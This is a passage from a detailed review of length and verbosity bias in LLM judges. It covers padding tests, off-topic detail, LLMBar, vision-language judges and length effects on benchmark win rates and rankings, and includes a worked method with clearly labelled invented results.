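GPT-3.5 failed on 91% of the doubled lists but changed only 10% of its verdicts in CALM. CALM used a newer version of GPT-3.5, but the difference in design probably matters more. In the repetitive-list test, the two answers had the same content, so even a slight preference for length could decide the verdict. In CALM, the padded answer was also the worse one, so its length had to outweigh the difference in quality. Failure rates from the two designs therefore can't be compared.

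Ye and colleagues similarly report that the biases they tested had less effect on these 500 pairs than on a second set, where the two answers were usually closer in quality. Someone comparing two good models will mostly have close pairs, so the table probably understates the bias they would see.

The robustness rate also doesn't show the direction of each change. It falls equally whether padding the worse answer makes a judge switch to that answer or away from it. When Ye and colleagues varied how much they lengthened the answers, some judges favored the very long ones less, while others favored them more. Counting switches toward and away from the padded answer separately would show the direction. So would padding the better answer in a second run, as Lukassen and colleagues did.

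Five students with experience in language processing checked the edits in CALM. By majority vote, they found that all of the lengthened answers were clearly longer and that 92.8% had no other change that might bias a judge. The other 7.2% is 36 of the 500 pairs. That is close to the padding effect for GPT-4-Turbo, which is 7.5 points or about 37 pairs, and larger than the effect for GPT-4o. The flawed pairs may not be the ones where the verdict changed, and recounting without them would show whether they matter.

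In the paper's printed example, the edit lengthens a terse calculation of a dot product but also fills it with slang such as "ya know". A judge biased toward length might still reject that answer for its tone, which would make the judge look more resistant to padding than it is.

Lai and colleagues found much larger effects with a similar design. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, and had Qwen2.5-72B roughly double the length of the worse answer. The error rate of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 24.9% to 58.5%, and that of Mistral-7B from 34.7% to 65.7%, so both judges did worse than chance. Both are much smaller than GPT-4o, which probably explains part of the difference from CALM.

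Lai and colleagues then cut the lengthened answers back to roughly their original size. The error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%, at or below their original levels. This suggests that the judges were responding to length rather than to Qwen's rewording. However, the cut also removed the end of each answer, possibly including its conclusion, which made the worse answer easier to reject. Qwen's instructions were also looser than those in CALM. Qwen had to keep the answer's outcome the same but could add new detail, so some of the added text may have been more than padding.

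### Why the test also needs truncated answers

A judge that always calls a tie, or always picks the shorter answer, will pass a padding test because it never picks the padded version. To catch such a judge, the evaluator needs a second set of pairs in which the longer answer is better.

*Judging the Judges* uses both expanded and shortened answers. For the first set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following, and an expanded version meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, or 2.8 times as many. For the second set, the researcher took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of its length.

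The score on the expanded pairs is the share in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of +0.44 on 50 pairs means the longer answer won 22 more times than the shorter one, for example 36 to 14 with no ties. The intervals in the table assume no ties, and ties would make them narrower.

| Judge | Score on 50 expanded pairs | 95% interval | Chose the complete answer (25 truncated pairs) |
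|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.19 to +0.69 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.15 to +0.65 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | −0.03 to +0.51 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.32 to +0.24 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −0.40 to +0.16 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro very likely favored the longer answers. Flash probably did too, although its interval just includes zero. GPT-4o's score comes from a difference of two pairs and Claude's from a difference of six, which is too few to show that either judge prefers short answers. Claude's score would be clearly different from zero only if nearly all of its other verdicts were ties.

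The truncated pairs help most in interpreting the results of GPT-4o and Claude. Both chose the complete answer almost every time, so neither indifference nor a preference for shorter text explains their near-neutral scores on the expanded pairs. The truncated pairs add little for the other three judges, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also choose the complete one every time. *Judging the Judges* nevertheless credits these three with some ability to recognize quality.

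The truncated set is also small. Llama's 88% is 22 of 25, with an exact confidence interval from 69% to 97%. Because the cut is mechanical, some shortened answers must break off before reaching a conclusion, and a judge could detect the abrupt ending without assessing what was missing.

The expanded pairs have problems too. In 16 of the 50, the version meant to be longer was shorter. The paper keeps these pairs and scores them by which answer had more words. That is a reasonable way to measure a preference for length, but in those pairs the longer answer is not a padded copy of the shorter one. Counting words before the test would have caught this. In the other 34, the expanded version may sometimes deserve to win, since elaboration that adds no facts could still improve a story or make a proof easier to follow.

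The order of the answers may also have affected the scores. The judges saw each pair in only one order, and the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50. In 2023, GPT-4 favored an answer for being first in 30% of verdicts and for being second in 5%. A judge with that bias and no preference for length would get a length score of about +0.09. *Judging the Judges* finds almost no position bias, but it tests for it with pairs of identical answers. This is a weak test, because the judges that Zheng and colleagues used always called a tie on identical answers and still favored the first of two similar ones. *Judging the Judges* also compares several remedies, and when its judges saw the answers in both orders, their length scores moved by up to 0.16.

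Readers should rely on the paper's table rather than its list of main claims. The list describes a preference for conciseness, with negative scores on the expanded pairs for all models, but the table has positive scores for three of the five, and the abstract agrees with the table. The claim may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis. According to the paper, the original scores mixed up the longer answer with the answer in first place and were later corrected.

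### How many pairs to use

The standard error of a score like the one in the table is

√((d − s²) / n)

where n is the number of pairs, s is the score, and d is the share of pairs in which the judge picked a winner. For a judge with no preference and no ties, s is 0 and d is 1, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√n. This gives a margin of 0.28 for 50 pairs, 0.20 for 100 and 0.10 for 400. If half the verdicts are ties, the margins shrink by about 30%.

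Fifty pairs are therefore enough to detect a judge that picks the longer answer 75% of the time, but too few to distinguish a judge that picks it 55% of the time from an unbiased one. A bias of that size could still change which of two similar models ranks higher.

Judging the same answer several times helps less than adding new answers. KC tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ten answers in each of four languages. The program padded each answer at two settings, and the judge compared every pair in both orders, giving 40 judgments per language. Under the paper's formula, both settings add one repeated sentence, so the 40 judgments are close to four repeats of the same ten comparisons.

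Qwen chose the padded answer in 7.5% of the judgments in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. KC concludes that the judge is much easier to fool in Hindi than in English, and suggests that it may have been trained on less Hindi. But the difference is between 10 judgments in Hindi and 3 in English, and each answer accounts for four judgments, so two unusual Hindi answers could produce the whole gap. KC acknowledges that ten answers per language are too few for stable estimates and plans to use at least 100.

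*BabelJudge* also combines several measures into one reliability score, which hides part of the problem. The score is multiplied by

1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1)

where v is the share of judgments in which the judge chose the padded answer. This factor stays at 1 until v passes one half. A judge could prefer the padded version in 50% of its judgments and lose nothing, even though every one of those choices was an error. In KC's results, the penalty was zero in all four languages. An evaluator who uses such a tool should look at v itself.

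### What tests on more recent judges add

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) added redundant but fluent text to one of two answers and tested judges from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr families. With the ordinary instructions, between 4% and 11% of the verdicts moved toward the padded answer, depending on the judge. The judges' written explanations leaned toward the padded answer in 30% to 55% of cases, and they shifted somewhat even where the verdict stayed the same.

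Xu and colleagues applied the idea to single-answer grading. They collected 4,500 questions from nine test sets and had seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, grade original and edited answers from 1 to 10. If an edit doesn't change the content, the average grade should stay the same. They tested seven biases, including length, and many of the edits across all seven didn't change the grade.

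In three open models, edits that lowered a grade also tended to shift the network's internal values during grading in a direction typical of that kind of edit. Adding this shift while the model graded an unedited answer reproduced the biased grade, and subtracting it while the model graded an edited answer restored the original grade. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. This suggests that the changes in grade are a fairly consistent response to such cues rather than noise.

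An evaluator who grades answers one at a time should run the padding test that way too. The judge then has no unpadded version to compare against and may react quite differently, as GPT-4 did with the news summaries of Huang and colleagues.

Most of the padding tests published in 2026 used judges from 2025 or earlier. The study by Norman and colleagues includes newer judges, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but tested them on ordinary answers rather than padded ones. The results for older models also vary too much to predict how a new one will behave. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave quite different results on the same 50 pairs.

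Testing the judge directly is cheaper than most evaluations. Judging 400 pairs in both orders takes 800 verdicts, which would cost $40 even at the 5 cents per verdict that Saito and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 in 2023. Reading the 400 edited answers to check that they contain nothing new will take far more effort than running the test.

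## Testing whether irrelevant detail beats a focused answer

A judge can reject padding by spotting the repetition, but to reject off-topic detail it has to work out what the user asked and ignore whatever doesn't help. When a model filled its answers with obvious tangents, GPT-4 chose them only about one time in ten. When the off-topic answer was polished and close to the subject, GPT-4 chose it about one time in three.

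### Desirability and information mass

A judge that prefers longer answers may be rewarding the extra information in them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that this is the main way length affects a win rate. They treat the quality a judge sees in an answer as a function of its "desirability" and its "information mass". Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and they define it as independent of length. Information mass is how much the answer says, which usually grows with length.

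To measure information mass, they turn each question and each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. They join the two vectors, center and rescale the result, and calculate a covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The entropy of such a matrix C is

H = −tr(C log C)

This is 0 if all the variation lies in one direction, and it grows as the variation spreads over more directions. Information mass is the entropy of the questions and answers together, minus the entropy of the questions alone:

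H(answer | question) = H(question, answer) − H(question)

This formula doesn't account for whether the content is true or helps answer the question. In the boiled-egg example, the remark about shells could add as much information mass as the advice about large eggs. So even if judges reward information mass, they may not be rewarding useful information.

A judge biased toward long answers is more likely to accept them, so desirability, defined as the judge's probability of accepting an answer, can't be independent of length. Hu and colleagues assume that it is. They also use prompts to change desirability but don't measure it directly.

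In a 2024 version of the paper, Hu and colleagues made quality proportional to the sum of the two parts, so enough extra information could make up for going off topic. In the published version, they claim only that quality depends on both, which leaves open how much of one can make up for a lack of the other.

### Answers full of tangents

Hu and colleagues used the GPT-4 preview of November 2023 both to write and to judge the answers. The questions came from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 for testing chat models, and from five smaller sets. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer and then several others using prompts meant to raise or lower their desirability.

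The prompt for off-topic answers asked GPT-4 to write a response full of trivia and to "diverge from the core topic" with unrelated details and anecdotes. The prompt for relevant answers asked it to address the question directly and explain how each related aspect mattered to the main issue. The prompt for logical answers asked it to move clearly from assumptions to conclusions. GPT-4 then compared each of these answers with the ordinary answer.

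| Answer compared with the ordinary one | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Range on the other five sets |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | 57.1% | 53.9% to 56.4% |
| Relevant | 54.0% | 51.3% to 56.7% |
| Ordinary answer copied three times | 13.0% | 7.5% to 18.3% |
| Self-contradictory | 10.6% | 7.5% to 13.5% |
| Full of tangents | 9.3% | 9.2% to 14.7% |
| Biased | 7.8% | 7.3% to 15.6% |
| Toxic | 4.2% | 1.2% to 10.6% |
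| Illogical | 3.0% | 2.3% to 6.1% |

GPT-4 clearly penalized tangents, but its preference for the relevant answers over the ordinary ones was much weaker. The relevant answers' win rate of 54.0% is only just distinguishable from an even split, because the margin of error with 805 questions is about 3.5 points. The ordinary answers were presumably on topic already, which left little to improve.

The other five sets add less evidence than they seem to, because AlpacaEval includes the 252 questions of the Self-Instruct set, the 80 of the Vicuna set and 156 from the Koala set. Only LIMA and WizardLM are separate collections. The answers with tangents won 11.7% of comparisons on LIMA and 9.2% on WizardLM.

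A more serious limitation is that the off-topic answers were no longer than the ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues limited the word count to match, then adjusted the limits and regenerated the answers until the information mass matched too. This was a sensible way to isolate desirability, but every tangent took the place of something useful. The experiment therefore doesn't test how GPT-4 judges a complete answer with tangents added, or a long rambling answer against a short focused one.

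We also can't tell from Hu and colleagues' work how much off-topic information a long answer would need to beat a focused one. They lowered desirability while holding information mass steady, and they raised information mass without trying to change desirability. They never raised information mass while lowering desirability, which is what adding irrelevant detail does.

GPT-4 was judging its own writing, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge could make the results specific to GPT-4. They found the same pattern when other models wrote the answers, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They also tried two open models as judges. Llama-3-70B gave results consistent with GPT-4's, but the much smaller Llama-3-8B had a stronger length bias, choosing the answers copied three times considerably more often.

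### Whether extra information excuses the judge

In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write concise answers and detailed ones. On AlpacaEval, the concise answers averaged 112 words, the ordinary ones 373 and the detailed ones 488. GPT-4 chose the concise answer over the ordinary one 16.0% of the time, and the detailed answer over the ordinary one 66.3% of the time. The detailed answers also had the highest information mass, so they conclude that judges reward information. But length and information rose together in this test, so the win rates alone can't show which one GPT-4 rewarded.

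People made choices similar to GPT-4's. In a study with 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry, the raters preferred the concise answer in 10.8% of cases and the detailed one in 61.6%. GPT-4 chose the detailed answers slightly more often than people did, but it also chose the concise ones more often. When a single prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic together, its answers won 70.2% of the time with GPT-4 as judge and 66.7% with human raters. If the extra text is on topic, a judge's preference for it may simply match people's.

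GPT-4 also answered the AlpacaEval questions at five lengths, for a benchmark that compares answers of similar length. The table shows how these answers did against the ordinary ones. Its figures come from the 2024 version of the paper.

| Average length (words) | Information mass | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
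| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Between 708 and 913 words, information mass still rises but the win rate falls by 4 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That may be right, but they don't measure desirability separately, so they could have explained a rise just as easily. The drop could also be due to chance. If the two groups of answers were independent samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points. It is probably somewhat smaller because the questions were the same.

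An example from Hu and colleagues is a better test of whether the information in longer answers justifies GPT-4's preference for them. The user asks whether a tweet that calls a woman an idiot is offensive. One answer discusses context, the nuances of language and the potential for harm in more than 500 words. The other makes similar points in about 200. GPT-4 chose the long answer, while people chose the short one. They write that the question is too simple to warrant so much text, and that the extra length artificially inflated the answer's perceived quality.

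The long answer did have more information in their sense, which may explain GPT-4's verdict but doesn't justify it, because the user didn't need the extra information. If information mass counted only content that helps to answer the question, off-topic detail would add only length, and we could call a preference for it a length bias without further argument.

### Off-topic answers that look better than the right one

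Tangents that GPT-4 writes deliberately are fairly easy to spot. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It has 419 pairs of answers, in which one follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. They adapted 100 of these pairs from existing collections of human preferences. In the other 319, which they call adversarial, the wrong answer tends to look better, for example because it has a more engaging tone or a neater format.

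For 134 of the adversarial pairs, the wrong answer is a good reply to a different request. Zeng and colleagues took an instruction from an existing collection and found a similar one that needed its own answer. If the first instruction was to list fruits high in vitamin C, for example, the second might be to explain why the body needs it. The right answer was a reply to the first instruction from a weak model based on LLaMA-7B. The wrong answer was the collection's own reply to the second instruction, written by a stronger model or, in one collection, by a person.

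For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For 47 pairs, GPT-4 tried to write an answer to the original instruction that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong. Zeng and colleagues wrote the remaining 46 themselves.

The researchers then filtered out the easy machine-made pairs. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts, and the researchers discarded the pair if most verdicts were right. They read the remaining pairs and edited or removed any in which the better answer was a matter of taste.

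Expert annotators agreed on 94% of the LLMBar pairs. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with 63% agreement between people on MT-Bench, but the 81% agreement on MT-Bench without ties is a fairer comparison because every LLMBar pair has a winner.

The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the right answer when the researchers told it to pick the better one without explaining its choice.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | GPT-4's accuracy |
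|---|---|---|
| Adapted from existing preference data | 100 | 93.5% |
| Good answer to a similar instruction | 134 | 64.2% |
| Good answer to an instruction altered by GPT-4 | 92 | 76.6% |
| Unhelpful answer written by GPT-4 | 47 | 76.6% |
| Constructed by the researchers | 46 | 75.0% |

Zeng and colleagues report an average of 73.1% for the adversarial pairs, which weights the four groups equally. Weighting every pair equally gives 71%. The best instructions they tried raised the 73.1% to 82.8%, still well below the experts. Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2 and Falcon did worse than chance, in ChatGPT's case partly because the filtering kept the pairs it had judged wrongly.

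Position bias doesn't explain most of GPT-4's errors on the 134 pairs with a neighboring instruction. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 120 of them (89.6%). That figure and its accuracy imply that it chose the right answer both times in 79 pairs. In the other 41, nearly a third of the total, it chose the answer to a question the user hadn't asked both times.

Hu and colleagues' tangents won only 9% of the time on AlpacaEval, and several factors could explain the difference from LLMBar. The same model wrote both of their answers, so the off-topic one had no advantage in fluency. In LLMBar, the off-topic answer usually came from a better writer and stayed close to the subject. LLMBar's filtering also removed many pairs that a judge would find easy. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most.

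Because of the filtering, GPT-4's error rate on LLMBar doesn't measure how often it makes this mistake in ordinary use. On the 100 pairs from existing data, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the experts. Most of these mistakes are likely to occur when one model writes better than the other but follows instructions less carefully.

LLMBar also doesn't isolate length, because Zeng and colleagues chose wrong answers for their appearance, not their word count. The data are public, though, so an evaluator can split the pairs by whether the right answer is longer or shorter and compare any judge's error rates on the two groups.

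Two later test sets target narrower versions of this weakness. EvalBiasBench (Park and colleagues, 2024) has separate groups of pairs for length and for "concreteness", a judge's tendency to favor answers with specifics such as figures and citations. The invented trial with 4,000 eggs would fit the concreteness group. The Focus subset of RewardBench 2 (2025) tests whether a judge can pick out a good, on-topic answer to an ordinary question.

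### When the richer answer is wrong

A judge can often check a text answer against the instruction alone, but it also has to check an answer about an image against the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* gives an example in which a user asks for the name of a park in a photo. One answer explains that the photo doesn't show the name. The other invents a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the name couldn't be determined.

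The researchers call this informativeness bias. An answer is more informative the further it goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. The researchers used GPT-4o to label the more informative answer in each pair, without showing it the image. They then calculated an error gap as they would for length, but grouped the pairs by whether people had chosen the more or the less informative answer.

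On a benchmark called MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they had chosen the more informative answer, and 26.3% when they had chosen the less informative one. Guessing would have given 50% in both groups, so GPT-4o was favoring the more informative answer, which it chose in about three quarters of the pairs in the second group. It also made little use of the images, since removing them lowered its overall accuracy by only one point, from 66.5% to 65.5%.

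More informative answers tend to be longer, so this could just be length bias. To find out, the researchers made a version of the benchmark in which the two answers in each pair were close in length.

| Judge | Informativeness gap, all pairs | Informativeness gap, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 points | 44.6 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 points | 36.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 points | 40.2 points |
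| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 points | 33.7 points |

Equalizing the lengths left more than half of each gap, so an evaluator who did only that would have missed most of the problem. The remaining gaps support Hu and colleagues' view that judges respond to information more than to length itself, but that is a poor defense of the judge, since the information it preferred was often wrong.

GPT-4o's figure may be too high because it labeled which answers were more informative as well as judging them. Its labeling instructions included helpfulness and relevance, so its labels may partly reflect a preference for those answers for other reasons. That can't fully explain the large gaps for the other three judges, which had no part in the labeling. Some of the human choices could also reflect a preference for brevity, although the researchers treat accuracy as the deciding factor whenever people chose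 the less informative answer.

The overall accuracy figures didn't show this because the less informative answer was the right choice in only 32% of pairs. When the researchers balanced the two groups, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Overall accuracy can hide the same problem in a text-only evaluation if the more detailed answer is the right choice for most questions.

Text judges may do better than these models because they don't have to interpret an image, but GPT-4 made a similar mistake with Wu and Aji's text answers. The Elo ratings based on its judgments imply that the long answer with several minor errors would beat the short correct one about 65% of the time.

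### A longer answer that covers fewer points

An answer can be accurate and still leave out things the user needed, and added background can make the omission harder to notice. None of the experiments above isolates this case, and neither do the truncated pairs in *Judging the Judges*, where the complete answer was always the longer one. Testing for it requires pairing a short answer that covers everything the user needed with a longer, accurate answer that leaves some of it out.

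The evaluator can build such pairs as follows.

1. Choose questions that call for specific points, such as how-to questions or requests with several parts.
2. Before anyone writes an answer, have someone who knows the subject list the required points. It should be possible to check each one with a yes or no, and leaving it out should matter to the user.
3. Write a short answer that covers every point.
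4. Delete some of the points to make a short, incomplete answer.
5. Add the same true but unnecessary background to both answers, which gives a long version of each.
6. Have a person who hasn't seen the judge's verdicts count the points in all four versions, and check that the background hasn't supplied a missing one.
7. Have the judge compare the versions in both orders, with the option of a tie.

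Suppose the question is "How do I descale my kettle with vinegar?" The required points are to fill the kettle with equal parts vinegar and water, boil it, leave it to stand, empty and rinse it, then boil fresh water and throw that away.

The short, complete answer has 44 words:

> Half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water and boil it. Switch it off and leave it for half an hour. Pour the liquid away and rinse the kettle. Boil some fresh water and throw that away before you make a drink.

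The long, incomplete answer has 76:

> Limescale is mostly calcium carbonate, which hard water leaves behind as it heats up. It is common where rain has passed through chalk or limestone on its way to the tap. To remove it, you can half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water, boil it, then pour the liquid away and rinse the kettle. Electric kettles first went on sale in the 1890s, and the earliest ones kept the heating element in a separate compartment under the water.

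The long answer covers three of the five points. Everything in it is true, and it explains where limescale comes from, which a judge could credit as depth. But someone who follows it may end up with scale still in the kettle and tea that tastes of vinegar. The short answer should win because it covers more of the points.

A verdict on one pair could be a fluke, so the evaluator repeats this with many questions. The table shows invented results for 100.

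| Comparison | Short, complete answer won | Tie or split | Other answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the short, incomplete answer | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| With the long, incomplete answer | 58 | 12 | 30 |
| With the long, complete answer | 20 | 30 | 50 |

When both answers are short, this judge detects missing points well and chooses the incomplete answer only 3 times. Adding background to the incomplete answer raises that to 30, an increase of 27 with a margin of error of 9 or 10, which is clearly more than chance. In the last row, where both answers cover all the points, the judge still often chooses the one with added background.

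Without the comparison between the two short answers, the 30 errors would be hard to interpret. If the judge had also chosen the short, incomplete answer 30 times, the background would have made no difference. The errors would then come from the judge overlooking omissions, and controlling for length wouldn't help.

The last row needs more care, because a tie would be a reasonable verdict and some users like to know why their kettle scales up. Before calling the preference a bias, the evaluator should ask people to compare a sample of the same pairs. The middle row depends less on taste, because the incomplete answer fails to do what the user wanted.

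Evaluators can use the same lists of required points on unedited model answers. They count the points each answer covers, select the pairs where the longer answer covers fewer, and check how often the judge chooses the longer one. This shows how the judge treats the kind of background that models add unprompted. The long answers will also differ from the short ones in other ways, so the edited pairs are still better for finding the cause of the judge's preference.

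A point count treats every point as equally important, although leaving the vinegar to stand probably matters more than rinsing. It also ignores false statements. An answer could cover all five points and then recommend adding bleach, which gives off toxic gas when mixed with vinegar, so someone still has to check the answers for errors. The method is of little use for open-ended requests such as the Hawaii blog post.

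### Conditions in which irrelevant detail wins or loses

The results so far suggest that a judge's response to irrelevant detail depends more on how obviously unhelpful the detail is than on how much of it there is.

| Condition | Judge | How often the worse answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious tangents replace useful content, with length unchanged | GPT-4 | 9% on AlpacaEval (Hu and colleagues) |
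| A polished answer to a similar instruction, selected for difficulty | GPT-4 | 36% (Zeng and colleagues) |
| A long answer with minor factual errors against a short correct one | GPT-4 | About 65%, estimated from Elo ratings (Wu and Aji) |
| The richer answer to a question about an image, when people preferred the other | GPT-4o | 74% (*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*) |

The percentages come from different kinds of pairs, so the rows can be compared only roughly. Smaller models are probably easier to mislead, judging by Llama-3-8B's response to copied text and the below-chance scores of weaker judges on LLMBar.

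None of these studies runs the simplest test of whether irrelevant detail helps, which is to add true but off-topic sentences to a complete answer and change nothing else. None compares a short, complete answer with a longer one that covers fewer points, or varies the amount of off-topic text to find the point at which a judge penalizes it. The judges in the table are also old, so an evaluator using a 2026 model can't assume that it shares GPT-4's mistakes or that it avoids them.

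## How length changes win rates, rankings and trained models

A judge can get many individual verdicts wrong and still rank models correctly. To test whether length affects a result, an evaluator can have one model answer the same questions concisely, normally and at length. The model's knowledge is the same each time, so if its win rate changes a lot, the score depends heavily on the length of its answers.

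### One model at three lengths

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ran this test on six models with AlpacaEval's 805 questions. AlpacaEval compares every model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

For the short answers, the researchers told each model to be "as concise as possible" without leaving out anything the user needed. For the long ones, they told it to answer "with as much detail as possible." The table gives the win rates before any correction for length.

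| Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo's normal score is 50% by definition, because its answers are compared with themselves. When told to be concise, it lost to its own normal answers 77% of the time. Claude 2.1 normally scored 2.6 points below Mixtral, but its detailed answers scored 6.1 points above Mixtral's normal ones and also beat GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers in score. Alpaca gained only 0.9 points from writing more, which could be chance.

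The order of the models, however, is nearly the same in every column. Only Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 trade places, and they are never more than 1.2 points apart. The ranking goes wrong when one model writes much longer answers than another.

Some of this change may be deserved, since the human raters in the study by Hu and colleagues also preferred more detailed answers. The test therefore gives only an upper limit on the effect of length bias. To estimate the effect more closely, an evaluator can have people judge a sample of the same pairs or check whether the concise answers leave out any required points.

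Dubois and colleagues call a benchmark "length gameable" if asking a model for longer or shorter answers significantly changes its score. One of their objections is that people read a win rate as a measure of the model, when a large part of it may come from one sentence about length in the prompt. This objection applies even if the longer answers are better.

Anyone repeating the test should record the average answer length under each instruction, because a model may ignore a request to be brief. If it does, an unchanged win rate would not show whether the judge has a length bias.

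On the public AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, some open models with long answers also ranked above Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4. Three open models that averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters won 31% to 35% of comparisons. Claude 3 Opus won 29.0% with an average of 1,388 characters, and GPT-4 won 23.6% with 1,365. Dubois and colleagues suspect that open models benefited from the benchmark's preference for length because their developers could use the benchmark as a target. However, Guanaco-13B, an older open model, won only 3.5% with 1,774 characters, so length alone was not enough for a high win rate.

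### When a biased judge gets the ranking wrong

A length preference changes the order of two models only if it helps one more than the other, and by more than the real difference between them. Suppose an unbiased judge would give models A and B win rates of q_A and q_B, and that A is better. Their answers have average lengths ℓ_A and ℓ_B, and the biased judge adds b points to a win rate for every 100 words. B overtakes A when

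b × (ℓ_B − ℓ_A) / 100 > q_A − q_B

For example, suppose that without length bias A's win rate would be 50% and B's would be 46%, and that b is 3 points per 100 words. If both write 450 words, both win rates are too high by the same amount, and A stays 4 points ahead. If A writes 250 words and B writes 350, B gains 3 points on A and is still 1 point behind. If A writes 250 words and B writes 450, B gains 6 points and leads by 2.

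The formula is only a rough guide, because extra words help less as an answer grows and a win rate can't exceed 100%. But it shows why length is most likely to change the ranking of close pairs. If A deserved an 80% win rate, B would need more than 1,100 extra words to catch up, and no judge is likely to keep rewarding added length up to that point.

In a study of judges that listen to spoken answers, a clear preference for longer answers did little damage to the ranking of models. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) converted conversations to speech from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. When people had called a pair a tie and one answer was at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer, all the judges preferred the longer answer. Yet GPT-4o-Audio's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where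 1 means the same order.

Manakul and colleagues give two reasons. The bias mostly affects pairs of similar quality, and ties made up only about 20% of the data. It also didn't favor particular models. The second reason matters more, because if one model had always written the longer answer, winning all its ties could easily have changed its rank.

A correlation of 0.90 is also possible when neighboring models are in the wrong order. In a ranking of ten models, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list still gives a correlation of 0.94. The correlation also can't reveal a preference for length that the judge shares with the voters.

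A judge's errors tend to cancel out over many questions unless they consistently favor one model. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent judges compare answers from nine models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with individual votes (Cohen's kappa of 0.30) but put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order as the voters. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, matched the voters' order on only 21 pairs, while a random order would be expected to match 18.

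Luna favored Anthropic's models much more than the voters did. Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably reach the voters' conclusion, using the 23 pairs of models with the clearest human preference. Luna didn't reliably reach it on 16 of those pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Collecting more verdicts would also fail to correct a preference for length if some models consistently wrote more than others.

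Longer answers still tend to rank higher in medical evaluations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the ranks that the same judge gave to answers to the same question, accounting for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and 3 places better in six-turn medical conversations. Because the comparison accounts for which model wrote each answer, better models writing more can't explain the gain. But a model's longer answers may also cover more of what the patient needs, so some of the gain may not be bias.

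### How large a gap must be before length is worth blaming

A one-point gap between two models may not reflect a real difference, so an evaluator should check that first. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much results vary across identical runs. Four judges assessed ten models, repeating every verdict ten times on the same answers, with each judge's version fixed and random sampling turned off.

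Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro still disagreed on about 5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nearly 10%, and two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on 0.24%. Most of these disagreements averaged out over a whole benchmark, and no model moved from beating the fixed opponent to losing to it, or the reverse.

The choice of questions caused more uncertainty than the judge did. With Gemini as judge, four of the nine neighboring pairs in a ranking of ten models were statistically indistinguishable on AlpacaEval, and six were on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions. Those counts would have been the same if the judge had always given the same verdict on the same answers. Running the judge again therefore helps little with these pairs, and more questions are needed to separate them.

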